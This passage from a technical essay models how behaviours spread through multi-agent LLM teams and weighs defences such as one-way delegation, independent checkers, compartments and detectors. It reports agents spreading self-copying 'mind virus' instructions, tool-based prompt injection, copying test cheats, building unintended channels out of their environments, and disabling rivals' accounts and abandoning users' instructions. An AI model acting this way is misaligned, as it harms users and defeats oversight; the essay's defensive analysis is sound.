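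Other features connect work that users might think of as separate. Anthropic lets Claude pass messages between a user's sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that remember what they learn and answer requests from a whole team in Slack. If many people's requests shape one agent's memory, that agent is a hub even if it never delegates.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to agents at other companies. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the agent that sends a task sees the card, the task's progress and the result, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A designer therefore can't map an outside agent's own connections, so two advisers that look independent may be reading the same notes.

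### Drawing the influence graph

A diagram of delegation leaves out most of these routes. A designer can draw a fuller one as follows.

1. List every agent and every store of text that more than one agent can reach, including memory, instruction files, task lists, repositories, package stores and public websites.
2. Draw an arrow from each agent to every store it can write to, and from each store to every agent that reads it. Add arrows for direct messages.
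3. Mark an arrow as pushed if the text enters the receiver's context automatically, and as pulled if the receiver decides to read it.
4. Note what each channel can carry and how often agents use it.
5. Compare the drawing with logs, because agents may use routes that nobody planned.

The table applies the first three steps to Claude Code.

| Channel | Writers | Readers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | lead | worker | pushed |
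| Final report | worker | lead | pushed |
| Direct message | any teammate | any teammate | pushed |
| Project instruction file | anyone with write permission | most agents, when they start | pushed |
| First 200 lines of a worker's memory file | earlier workers of the same type | later workers of the same type | pushed |
| Rest of the memory folder | earlier workers of the same type | later workers of the same type | pulled |
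| Shared task list | lead and teammates | lead and teammates | pulled |
| Code repository | agents with write permission | any agent that opens the file | pulled |

Pushed messages resemble Birth-death updating, and pulled messages resemble death-Birth updating. The instruction file loads automatically, like a pushed message, but only when a new agent starts with an empty context, so its timing is closer to death-Birth updating. Under that rule, the nodes with the most links are the most dangerous starting points. Nearly every agent reads the instruction file, so it deserves at least as much protection as the orchestrator.

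Anthropic recommends storing a worker's memory with the project, where version control can copy it to other people's computers. A2A's "push notifications", by contrast, add no new route between agents. A client can poll for news of a task, keep a connection open or have the news posted to an address, but in each case the client chose the agent that is replying.

For the comparison with logs, Liu and colleagues built a program that reconstructs a team's network from its records. A language model proposes up to 24 relations, such as control, feedback or reading from a shared pool, and cites the messages that show each one. Fixed rules then check the citations and add shared reads that the model missed. The complete graph of ten agents has 45 links, more than the model can propose, so the program can identify the kind of network but may not find every link.

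Once the graph is drawn, the designer can decide which arrows to remove or restrict. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build separation into the structure of a system and not rely on prompts for it. An agent would treat another agent's message as a limited contribution, not as a command. The paper is a survey, so the evidence for any particular restriction comes from the models and experiments below.

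### One-way delegation and structured replies

If an orchestrator instructs workers but reads nothing they write, it is the only root of the graph, and no behaviour that starts in a worker can take over. In the infection model, the invasion factor is zero no matter how susceptible the agents are, because influence never returns to an agent it has passed through.

In practice the orchestrator has to collect results. Structured replies are a compromise in which a worker reports a test result or picks an answer from a fixed list. Actual formats are often looser. An experimental Codex feature, which OpenAI's September documentation no longer describes, let developers specify the fields of each worker's reply. In OpenAI's example, all four fields, including "summary" and "follow_up", held ordinary text, so a worker could have put an instruction in any of them.

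Claude Code lets worker agents report to the lead agent in free text. It adds a header with a notice that instructions in the report do not carry the user's authority, and it scans the report to flag text that imitates system messages. The scan does not check whether the content is malicious, and Anthropic warns that it is no substitute for restricting what a worker can access.

The case for structured replies rests mostly on inference from the mind-virus experiments. Every successful idea in them contained an explicit instruction to spread it, and a yes-or-no field can't hold such an instruction. Numbers can also carry influence, since conversations about selected three-digit numbers slightly shifted agents' preferences in *Thought Virus*.

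Tight message formats may leave a worker with no way to explain a mistake it finds in its instructions. They also leave few alternative routes for evidence. The same weakness stopped nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' hierarchies from finishing their tasks when messages failed.

### Caps on links and messages

Cutting links evenly does not make a takeover less likely in the Moran process. It lowers the invasion factor only if it leads agents to send fewer messages, so a cap on messages is the more dependable control.

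Suppose each message converts its reader with probability 0.25. In a fully connected team of ten, an adopter that writes once to every colleague converts 2.25 of them on average. If it can send only three messages, it converts 0.75 on average, whoever receives them. In Claude Code's teams, reaching everyone by direct message already takes some extra effort, because a teammate must write to each recipient separately. But an entry in the shared task list reaches them all at once, so a cap on messages alone would not limit this kind of spread.

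In Microsoft's test, a self-forwarding message circulated until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. This gives some practical support for such limits, but they also stop honest agents from sending corrections.

Permanent caps on contacts can also make conventions easier to overturn, as they did for two models in Passaro and colleagues' simulations when each agent had four fixed neighbours. A designer could therefore limit messages but rotate the recipients, which may avoid isolated pockets of agents. Rotation would also spread a new behaviour to every part of the team, so it suits teams that already share good conventions better than teams whose members might be compromised.

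### Independent checks on the hub

An orchestrator that checks its workers also needs checking, because a hub that other agents mostly read from is a dangerous place for a new behaviour to start.

A diagram can make this checking look stronger than it is. In Claude Code, a teammate that has finished planning sends the lead an approval request, which the lead's session grants on arrival without the lead reviewing the plan. In the tool's automatic permission mode, a separate classifier adds a more substantial check by reviewing messages between agents before delivery, as well as each subagent's final report.

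A checker's value depends on whether it repeats its mistakes. A compromised orchestrator has to get nine instructions past the checker to convert nine workers. A checker that catches only 30% of bad instructions would let all nine through 4% of the time if its errors were independent. If the instructions were alike and the checker judged them all the same way, it would let all nine through 70% of the time.

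A developer could make the checker less likely to share the orchestrator's errors by running it on a different model and showing it the user's original request without the orchestrator's reasoning. The checker should be able to block instructions but not rewrite them, because a checker that writes text for every worker becomes another hub. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that a verifier biased towards false claims amplified errors more than a compromised ordinary agent did.

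### Compartments joined by few bridges

Splitting the ten agents into two fully connected teams of five, with one link between them, lowers the largest eigenvalue from 9 to 4.24. If an adopter converts each neighbour 0.25 times on average, the invasion factor falls from 2.25 to 1.06. Adding a file that all ten agents read and write raises it to 1.48. Most of the benefit of splitting comes from having fewer links overall. Without the file, removing the link between the teams would lower the factor only from 1.06 to 1, but the behaviour could then reach no more than five agents.

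Software can enforce some compartments. Claude Code can give a worker a separate copy of the repository and block commands that would run in the main one. Merging the worker's changes is then the bridge between the two copies and a natural point for a review. In the six-agent mind-virus experiment, a bottleneck after the starting agent kept adoption low, although the researchers had not optimized their prompts to survive two steps of transmission.

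Compartments can also protect a bad behaviour, as they did in the simulations of replacers, which target agents of the other type. Developers who expect agents to correct one another may therefore do better with more links between groups.

### Resets and read-only files

Resetting an agent shortens the time during which it can pass a behaviour on. Suppose an agent with the behaviour has a 5% chance of converting each neighbour during a task. To keep the invasion factor below 1, the ten agents would have to restart from a trusted prompt at least every six tasks on the star and every two on the complete graph. Adding a shared file to the star shortens the interval to four tasks, and someone would have to restore the file just as often.

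Restarting an agent does little to remove its habits if the new agent picks them up from old notes. In Claude Code, each new subagent starts with a fresh context, but if it has persistent memory, its predecessors' notes are included in its prompt. A resumed subagent keeps its full history. Turning on memory also gives a subagent tools for writing and editing files, so one designed as read-only may gain outgoing links.

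Making an agent's identity file read-only should also help, though the size of the benefit is unknown. In the mind-virus chain, agents carrying an idea spread it most readily when they had stored it in that file. The file can also hold a warning against such ideas.

Resetting a few agents at a time may not be enough. The populations that De Marzo and colleagues studied sometimes kept an opinion after the agents that first promoted it had gone, so a restarted agent could learn it again from the others. Resetting all the agents together would avoid this, but it would also erase useful notes about the project. It would not remove habits that come from training, as the return of the message board at OpenAI showed.

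### Different models on either side of a bridge

By default, subagents in both companies' tools inherit the model of the agent that started them, with a few exceptions. An idea that influences one agent is therefore likely to influence the next. If the agent on the far side of a bridge used a different model, an idea would have to influence both models to spread across it.

The gain is easiest to calculate for a star. Let τ be the number of times an adopter exposes each neighbour, and let the orchestrator and the workers adopt with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Going from workers to the orchestrator and back multiplies the number of adopters by 9τ²q₁q₂, so

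**invasion factor = 3τ√(q₁q₂)**

With τ = 1 and both probabilities at 0.5, the factor is 1.5. Replacing only the orchestrator with a model that is a tenth as susceptible lowers it to 0.47. Under these assumptions, making the orchestrator resistant protects the team about as well as making all nine workers equally resistant.

Susceptibility varied widely between models in the mind-virus experiments, but a model that resists one idea may accept another, as GPT-5.4 did. A developer would have to test the particular pair of models on several kinds of behaviour, and might have to accept lower quality at the hub to get a model that resists.

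### Cutting off or discounting suspect agents

The measures so far apply to every agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to restrict only the agents that look compromised. Their program, *G-Safeguard*, does three things after each round of conversation.

1. It converts each agent's statements, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A graph neural network, which combines the data for each agent with the data for its neighbours, estimates the chance that the agent is compromised.
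3. The program removes every outgoing link of the agents it flags before the next round.

The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly in four of the tests. The misleading agents argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions, and the tool attacks used malicious text from external tools.

| Model, graph and attack | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
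|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star, misleading agents | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o, chain, misleading agents | 22.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, star, tool attack | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star, tool attack | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

In the first three rows, cutting links kept the share close to its starting value, as expected from a measure that stops spread but does not repair agents already affected. It made the result worse in the last row, and also for Claude 3.5 Haiku under tool attack on all four graphs tested. The detector, trained on conversations between eight agents, also worked in larger teams, cutting the share in a team of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%. All the models date from 2024, and newer agents may hide an attack better.

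Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program can act only after an agent has been compromised. How much this delay matters depends on the graph. Suppose an adopter converts each neighbour with probability 0.25 per round, and the detector catches 80% of adopters in each round. An adopter then sends messages for 1.25 rounds on average, which gives an invasion factor of 0.94 on the ten-agent star and 2.81 on the complete graph. Detection would be fast enough to contain the behaviour only on the star.

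False alarms are the main drawback of cutting off agents that a detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags each of nine honest agents in 10% of rounds, it cuts off at least one of them in 61% of rounds. In a star topology, cutting off the orchestrator stops all work.

Credibility scoring is gentler, because it reduces an agent's influence on the final answer without removing it. In the system of Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with the same score. After each question, a judge rates the team's answer between −1 and 1, and the system updates each score:

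**new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × agent's contribution × rating)**

In a system tested by Ebrahimi and colleagues, a trusted coordinator gives more weight to agents with higher scores. Each team had five small models, three of them hostile. Scoring raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 agents on school maths problems from 65% to 75.5%. The researchers report gains for every model on every benchmark, but their table shows that Mistral lost seven points on research questions.

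The scores take effect only when the coordinator combines answers, so hostile agents can still mislead their neighbours before then. Scores can also be slow to react. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a contribution of one fifth, an agent that turned hostile after earning a good score would have to give 35 wrong answers before its score halved. The source of the rating is a more serious weakness for safety. If code that cheats on its tests fools the judge, the agent that wrote it gets a higher score and the coordinator gives that agent more influence.

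### The ten-agent system redesigned

One-way delegation is the clearest starting point for redesigning the ten-agent system. Under either copying rule, a behaviour that starts at a random node takes over with probability 1/10, because it takes over if and only if it starts at the orchestrator.

Free-text reports weaken both results. The table shows by how much, using exact solutions for Birth-death updating at r = 1.1. It assumes that an instruction always changes a worker's behaviour and that a report changes the orchestrator's behaviour with some fixed probability.

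| Chance that a report changes the orchestrator | Takeover from the orchestrator | Takeover from a worker | Takeover from a random node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.591 | 0.058 | 0.111 |
| 1/9 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.199 | 0.182 |

When the probability is 1/9, the orchestrator receives as much influence as it sends, and the star behaves exactly like the complete graph. The star amplifies selection above that value and suppresses it below. Structured replies therefore have to make the orchestrator much harder to influence than its workers, but they don't have to be perfect.

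They also move the risk from the workers to the orchestrator, which helps if most trouble starts in workers. This is plausible when workers read web pages and logs while the orchestrator reads little besides the user's request. If 99 in 100 new behaviours start in workers, the chance of takeover is 0.010 with perfectly one-way delegation, 0.063 if 1% of reports get through and 0.197 if all of them do.

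The shared memory file can undo this protection. If the workers read and write it but the orchestrator ignores it, a behaviour that starts in one worker reaches five of them in 19% of runs and all nine in 7%, before the orchestrator's instructions eventually remove it. Without the file, the behaviour would never leave the first worker. If all ten agents, including the orchestrator, use the file equally, the graph is complete and the behaviour has a 0.148 chance of taking over permanently, whichever agent it starts in.

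A better arrangement keeps the file but lets only the orchestrator write to it. Workers can still read which commands work and which tests fail, and they propose new entries in their structured replies. They restart from a fixed prompt between tasks. The orchestrator remains the only root, so using a resistant model and an independent checker matters most there. This system is slower, and every useful discovery has to fit the reply format and wait for the orchestrator to record it.

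### Accuracy, speed and resistance to tipping

The table separates what theorems or exact calculations establish about the models, what experiments and simulations have found, and what designers can only infer.

| Option | Theorem or calculation | Experiment or simulation | Inference for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way delegation | 1/10 chance of takeover from a random node, certain from the orchestrator | successful mind viruses contained instructions to spread them | fixed fields close most of the route back |
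| Caps on links | even cuts slow takeover but leave its chance unchanged | four fixed neighbours made some conventions easier to overturn | rotating contacts may avoid isolated pockets |
| Caps on messages | with a fixed budget, the number of links does not affect the threshold | action limits ended a circulating attack | caps should cover shared files |
| Checked hubs | a neutral behaviour from the star's centre takes over half the time under death-Birth updating | hostile hubs and biased verifiers did severe damage | checkers should block text, not write it |
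| Compartments | invasion factor falls from 2.25 to 1.06 in the example | a bottleneck lowered adoption among six agents | reviews belong at the bridges |
| Resets and read-only files | shorter carriage lowers the invasion factor | ideas outside the identity file spread less | files need resetting along with agents |
| Mixed models | one resistant hub can bring a star below the threshold | susceptibility varied widely between models | the most resistant model belongs at the hub |
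| Cutting suspects' links | late detection can suffice on a star but not on the complete graph | G-Safeguard limited most attacks and worsened some | it works best as a second line of defence |
| Credibility scores | – | accuracy usually rose with three of five agents hostile | successful cheats could gain influence |

No graph does best on every measure, because each link affects several of them. In a team of ten agents that are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of an agent's own answer and its neighbours' is right 72% of the time on a ring, where each agent has two links, and 83% with eight links per agent. At 0.25 conversions per link, the same change raises the invasion factor from 0.5 to 2. With more links, most of the simulated populations also agree sooner, and the critical mass rises for some models. A sparse team gives people more time to stop an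 error, but it may be less accurate, slower to agree and easier to tip into a bad convention.

A designer can ease this conflict by giving each purpose its own channel. A program can collect the agents' answers and count the votes before any agent sees the others' answers, which preserves the accuracy of a dense network without letting text or conformity spread through it. Conventions such as file formats can go in a read-only instruction file, where persistent agents cannot overturn them, however many there are. Free text is then needed only on the few links where agents must explain something to one another. The drawback is that agents cannot correct a bad convention in the instruction file, so it stays until a person notices.

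## Where the evolutionary analogy fails

AI agents violate most of the assumptions behind the Moran process. Some of the resulting errors make the estimated probability of takeover too low, and others make it too high. Extensions of the model correct several of these errors.

### Adopting a behaviour need not displace another

In the Moran process, a copy replaces the node's previous behaviour, so the usual behaviour can regain nodes in the same way it loses them. Agents can instead add a new behaviour to their old ones, as when carriers in the mind-virus experiments merged an idea with their existing instructions. If agents never lost what they added, a new behaviour would eventually spread from one adopter to everyone in a connected team, whatever the value of r, and the Moran process would understate the spread. It can also overstate the harm, because an agent that now advocates for whales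 may still write good code. Infection models correct this error by letting an agent adopt one behaviour without giving up another.

In an Anthropic experiment, agents could literally displace one another's work. Three copies of one model each had orders to rewrite the same Python server program in a different language, so an agent that installed its version displaced a colleague's. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a colleague's.

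Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Even these contests fit the Moran process poorly. A locked-out agent can no longer overwrite the winner, and the process has no equivalent of a truce. The agents could also negotiate what counted as fitness. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

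### Copies change, and so does their fitness

The Moran process copies a type exactly, whereas agents reword what they pass on. Suppose each carrier of a harmful idea produces 1.1 new carriers on average, and 80% of them keep the harmful part. The harmful version then has an invasion factor of 0.88 (1.1 × 0.8) and tends to die out, while the idea as a whole continues to spread. A model that assumes exact copying would overestimate the spread of the harmful version in this case, and underestimate it if rewording made the idea more infectious. A model with several types can represent both cases, but the modeller has to know the versions and how fast each one spreads.

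Relative fitness is also constant in the model. Among agents, it depends on the task, the wording and how many other agents already have the behaviour. If agents conform to the majority, a new behaviour is at a disadvantage while it is rare and at an advantage once it is common. A single average value of r would then overstate the chance that a behaviour spreads from one agent and understate the chance that it spreads from a large group. Evolutionary game theory addresses this by making fitness depend on the number of agents of each type, but this requires measuring more quantities.

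Even a constant r would have to be measured precisely. On a complete graph of a hundred agents, the chance of takeover rises from 4.8% at r = 1.05 to 13.0% at r = 1.15. Vaid measured how often agents copied an accepted cheat, but r also depends on how often agents that have started to cheat return to honest work.

### Agents can refuse

A node in the Moran process takes on whatever type arrives. Agents can judge a message and reject it, so the process overstates the spread of anything they recognise as harmful. They can also accept only part of a message. In the mind-virus chain, some agents inspected an install script before running it, so the instruction to run the script spread more widely than the act of running it.

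Infection models represent refusal as a probability, through the susceptibility q, but usually treat each agent's decision as independent. Copies of one model may all judge a message alike. If nine workers each have a 50% chance of refusing and decide independently, all nine refuse about 0.2% of the time. If they always decide alike, all nine refuse half the time and accept otherwise. The average number of adopters is 4.5 in both cases, so a test that reported only the average would miss the difference. Agents that refuse and also convert the sender require a different mathematical model, such as the one for replacers.

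### Adopters can open their own links

The links in the Moran process are fixed and equally available to both types. In the incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated, however, agents in separate closed environments built a channel that their developers had not intended. A fixed graph therefore understates the spread of any behaviour that leads agents to look for new contacts.

*An extension of the Moran process using type-specific connection graphs* (2017) partly repairs the analogy by giving residents and mutants separate graphs. Suppose the ordinary members of the ten-agent system communicate only along the star, while agents with the new behaviour write to everyone. Solving the equations at r = 1.1 gives the new behaviour a 0.81 chance of taking over from a random node, compared with 0.18 if both types keep to the star. Ordinary workers can overwrite only the orchestrator, so they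 do nothing to stop adopters from converting other workers directly.

The paper proves that no pair of graphs can raise the chance above 1 − 1/(r + N), which is 0.91 for this team. But to calculate the actual chance, a designer must know in advance which links the adopters will create.

### Many agents can turn at the same moment

The Moran process starts with one mutant, and every later mutant descends from it. But agents that share a model, a prompt and a task can all take up a behaviour at once without any contact. In his August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that this makes misalignment that appears only in certain situations more dangerous than it looks, because if one copy becomes misaligned in a given context, others in that context are likely to become misaligned too. He warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents, which could happen even if no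 agent held a hidden goal across all its work.

Anderson argues that a sudden turn can happen either because agents pass a behaviour to one another or because something in a shared environment affects them all. For example, many agents at an AI company work in the same code repository, so a persuasive text or a hidden trigger in one file could change every agent that reads it. A graph can represent a shared cause like this if the designer includes the file as a node, but not if the cause lies in the agents' training or in a task that is impossible to complete honestly.

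Anthropic's experiments show how alike copies can be. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

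The correlation ρ between agents' errors gives a rough measure of the problem. If every pair of N agents has the same correlation, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent agents:

**N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

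Other evidence suggests that buying models from several companies gives less independence than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program, many of which failed in the same places. The paper also cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

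The highest published correlations should be read with some caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they had nothing else in common.

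### One starter compared with many

The Moran process can accommodate a common cause if the calculation starts with k mutants. On the complete graph, the number of mutants, m, is r times as likely to rise as to fall. A rise multiplies the quantity r^−m by 1/r and a fall multiplies it by r, so its average change is a factor of

[r × (1/r) + 1 × r] / (r + 1) = 1.

The average of r^−m therefore never changes. It starts at r^−k, and it ends at r^−N if the mutants take over or at 1 if they die out. If F is the chance of takeover, then r^−k = F × r^−N + (1 − F), which gives the formula quoted earlier for several starters:

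**F = (1 − r^−k) / (1 − r^−N)**

The table applies this to a hundred agents. For r = 1, where the formula does not apply, the chance is k/N.

| Agents that start the behaviour | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 20% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Galanis and colleagues note that under Birth-death updating, the formula holds on every isothermal graph, wherever the k mutants are. Under death-Birth updating, *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) proves that isothermal graphs match the complete graph only approximately, when r is close to 1.

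Correlation between agents can make takeover more or less likely, depending on r. Suppose each of the hundred agents has a 1% chance of starting the behaviour at the beginning of a project. If they start independently, the behaviour takes over in 8.7% of projects at r = 1.1. If they all start together or not at all, it takes over in 1%. At r = 0.9, correlation instead raises the chance of takeover, from about three in a million to 1%. A common cause can therefore give every agent a behaviour that would almost never have spread through the team by copying.

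When all the agents change their behaviour at once, a monitor has no chance to notice the first few cases before the rest follow, and no arrangement of links can delay the change. Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. He thinks AI companies underestimate correlated failures, though he considers them less dangerous than deliberate coordination between scheming agents. It remains uncertain how strong the effect is in practice, because his argument relies on a few incidents in which agents also influenced one another.

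### Attackers, small teams and powerful agents

Averaging the chance that a behaviour spreads over random starting nodes suits behaviours that arise by accident, but an attacker can choose the starting node. In a star network where the workers mostly read from the orchestrator, for example, the attacker can start with the orchestrator. Calculating the chance of spread from each node and planning for the highest accounts for this.

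Choosing the best starting agents is harder when agents need several confirmations before they adopt a behaviour. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) cites a proof that using the starting nodes' local links to predict how far such a behaviour will spread is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. Hubs may therefore be a poor guide to where a behaviour will spread best, for both attackers and defenders. In a team of ten, however, either side could simulate every possible start.

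Many of the theorems also don't cover small teams, because they describe what happens as N grows without limit. Applied to a small team, they can give estimates that are too high or too low, but exact calculation avoids this error. Ten agents with two possible behaviours have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements, so an ordinary computer can solve the equations for any graph of that size. Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, studied small populations and found that more processes share the complete graph's chance of takeover than researchers had realised. They also found that the usual proof of the isothermal theorem has a gap, because it assumes that the next change in the number of mutants never depends on where the mutants are. They prove a more general version of the theorem with an argument like the one used above for k mutants.

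Extending the process does not help when one agent can do the damage alone. Takeover measures how many agents have a behaviour, but a single agent with permission to delete a database can do so even if no other agent adopts the behaviour. Li (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argues for giving each agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and enforcing those limits outside the model. If each of ten agents independently has a 1% chance of going wrong in a project, at least one will do so in 9.6% of projects. Giving the dangerous permission to only one of them lowers the chance of harm to 1% without changing any links between agents.

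### Whether topology matters more than the model

Several of these failures depend on which model the agents run on. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the pattern of interaction determines whether a group of agents is safe, while the scale and alignment of the models affect only how severe the problems are. Safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, so they think developers and regulators who test single models are testing the wrong thing.

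Their experiment used 5,760 invented credit applications and four agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn, in each of the 24 possible orders, and the last one decided. In the other, the four agents judged independently and a fifth combined their views. The researchers tested both arrangements with models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

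With the smallest model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order of the agents. Putting the risk manager first produced the fewest approvals. Large models in a sequence agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an early error. When agents judged independently, the order no longer mattered, but the smallest model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

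These results show that topology matters, but they don't show that the choice of model is irrelevant. With independent judgements, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high scores, so it largely avoided the collapse. Speaking order also mattered less for large models. For them, the paper gives the range of approval rates as 14 points in one place and at least 21 in another, compared with at least 28 and 59 for small models. The paper nevertheless argues that scale makes the problem worse. Near-perfect agreement also need not be a cascade, because four copies of one model may reach the same verdict independently.

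Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, varied both the model and the topology. They gave teams of agents harmful requests from a malicious user and counted how many the teams completed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. In the mesh, agents communicated directly with each other, without a coordinator.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
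|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No topology was safest in every case. The last column covers only 44 desktop tasks, so the gap there between the star and the chain is three tasks. On browser tasks, agents in the mesh could see the whole request, while those in the star received only single steps, such as a click or a form to fill in. Harm could therefore occur without any agent adopting a misaligned behaviour. The Moran process doesn't cover this case because it models the spread of a mutant, and here there is none.

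The choice of model often mattered more than the division of roles. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. Splitting the browser work between two specialists raised the completion rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. Models with strong safety training usually showed little harmful behaviour for topology to amplify, although even strong models became more vulnerable under simple delegation on the desktop tasks.

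The mind-virus experiments support the same conclusion. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not evolve an idea that made Claude Haiku 4.5 leak secrets and spread the instruction, but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most ideas until the researchers emptied its identity file. Adding a short warning to models' identity files protected even susceptible models.

In an infection model, the invasion factor is the product qτλ. The agents' model and instructions largely determine their susceptibility q, and the graph determines λ. For ten agents in a connected, undirected graph, λ ranges from 1.92 on a line to 9 on the complete graph. At a fixed exposure per link, rearranging the links can therefore change the invasion factor at most 4.7-fold, whereas a warning that cuts susceptibility from 50% to 5% reduces it tenfold.

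*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Bajaj and colleagues. In its simulation of 10,000 agents, algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well the parts of a network hold together, did not explain which opinion a population reached. Populations of four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. The connectivity result conflicts less with the work of Passaro and colleagues than the paper's title suggests. They found that the graph seldom changed which word won, but did change how fast it won and how few committed agents could overturn it.

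Bajaj and colleagues recommend that developers test a system under several orders and arrangements before release. This recommendation does not depend on their stronger claim, and Hagag and colleagues' results support running the tests with the exact model and instructions that the system will use.

### Choosing a model

A developer can find out which model suits a behaviour with three tests.

1. Give isolated copies the same prompt and task. If as many take up the behaviour as in the linked team, a common cause explains it.
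2. Show an agent one colleague with the behaviour, then two, then more. A steady rise in adoption suggests an infection model, and a sudden jump suggests a threshold model.
3. Check whether adopters give up their old behaviour, and whether a colleague who still has it can win them back. The Moran process needs both.

Records of a past outbreak can help when such tests are impossible. Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, simulated networks of 1,000 people who adopted a behaviour by infection, by threshold or spontaneously. The researchers identified the mechanism from the times at which a person and their neighbours adopted the behaviour, and were right 87% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. However, they knew the rates and thresholds, which a developer seldom would. Infection and threshold were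 hardest to tell apart when both spread quickly. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses the order in which a behaviour reaches the nodes. Behaviours that spread by infection tend to reach hubs early, while those that require a certain share of neighbours to have adopted them tend to reach hubs later.

| Behaviour | Model | What to measure | Effect of the links |
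|---|---|---|---|
| A working method or version that replaces another | Moran process | relative fitness, and whether senders overwrite or receivers copy | even cuts slow takeover, while hubs can change its chance |
| A false claim, a self-copying instruction or a shared exploit | infection | chance of adoption per exposure, and time to correction | extra readers help it grow |
| A file format, a naming rule or a norm | threshold | share or number of colleagues needed | clusters can help it start or keep it out |
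| The same response to an impossible task, a prompt or past training | common cause | how often isolated copies act alike | none at the start |

Some behaviours need one model for how they start and another for how they spread. Several agents may start to cheat independently because they share an impossible task, and others may then copy a method that one of them posts. The test with isolated copies gives the number of starters, k, and a model of spread can then predict whether cheating takes over. If ten agents in a hundred would cheat alone, and the rest copy cheating 10% more readily than honest work, the Moran process on a complete graph gives a 61% chance of takeover. Assuming a single starter would give 9%.
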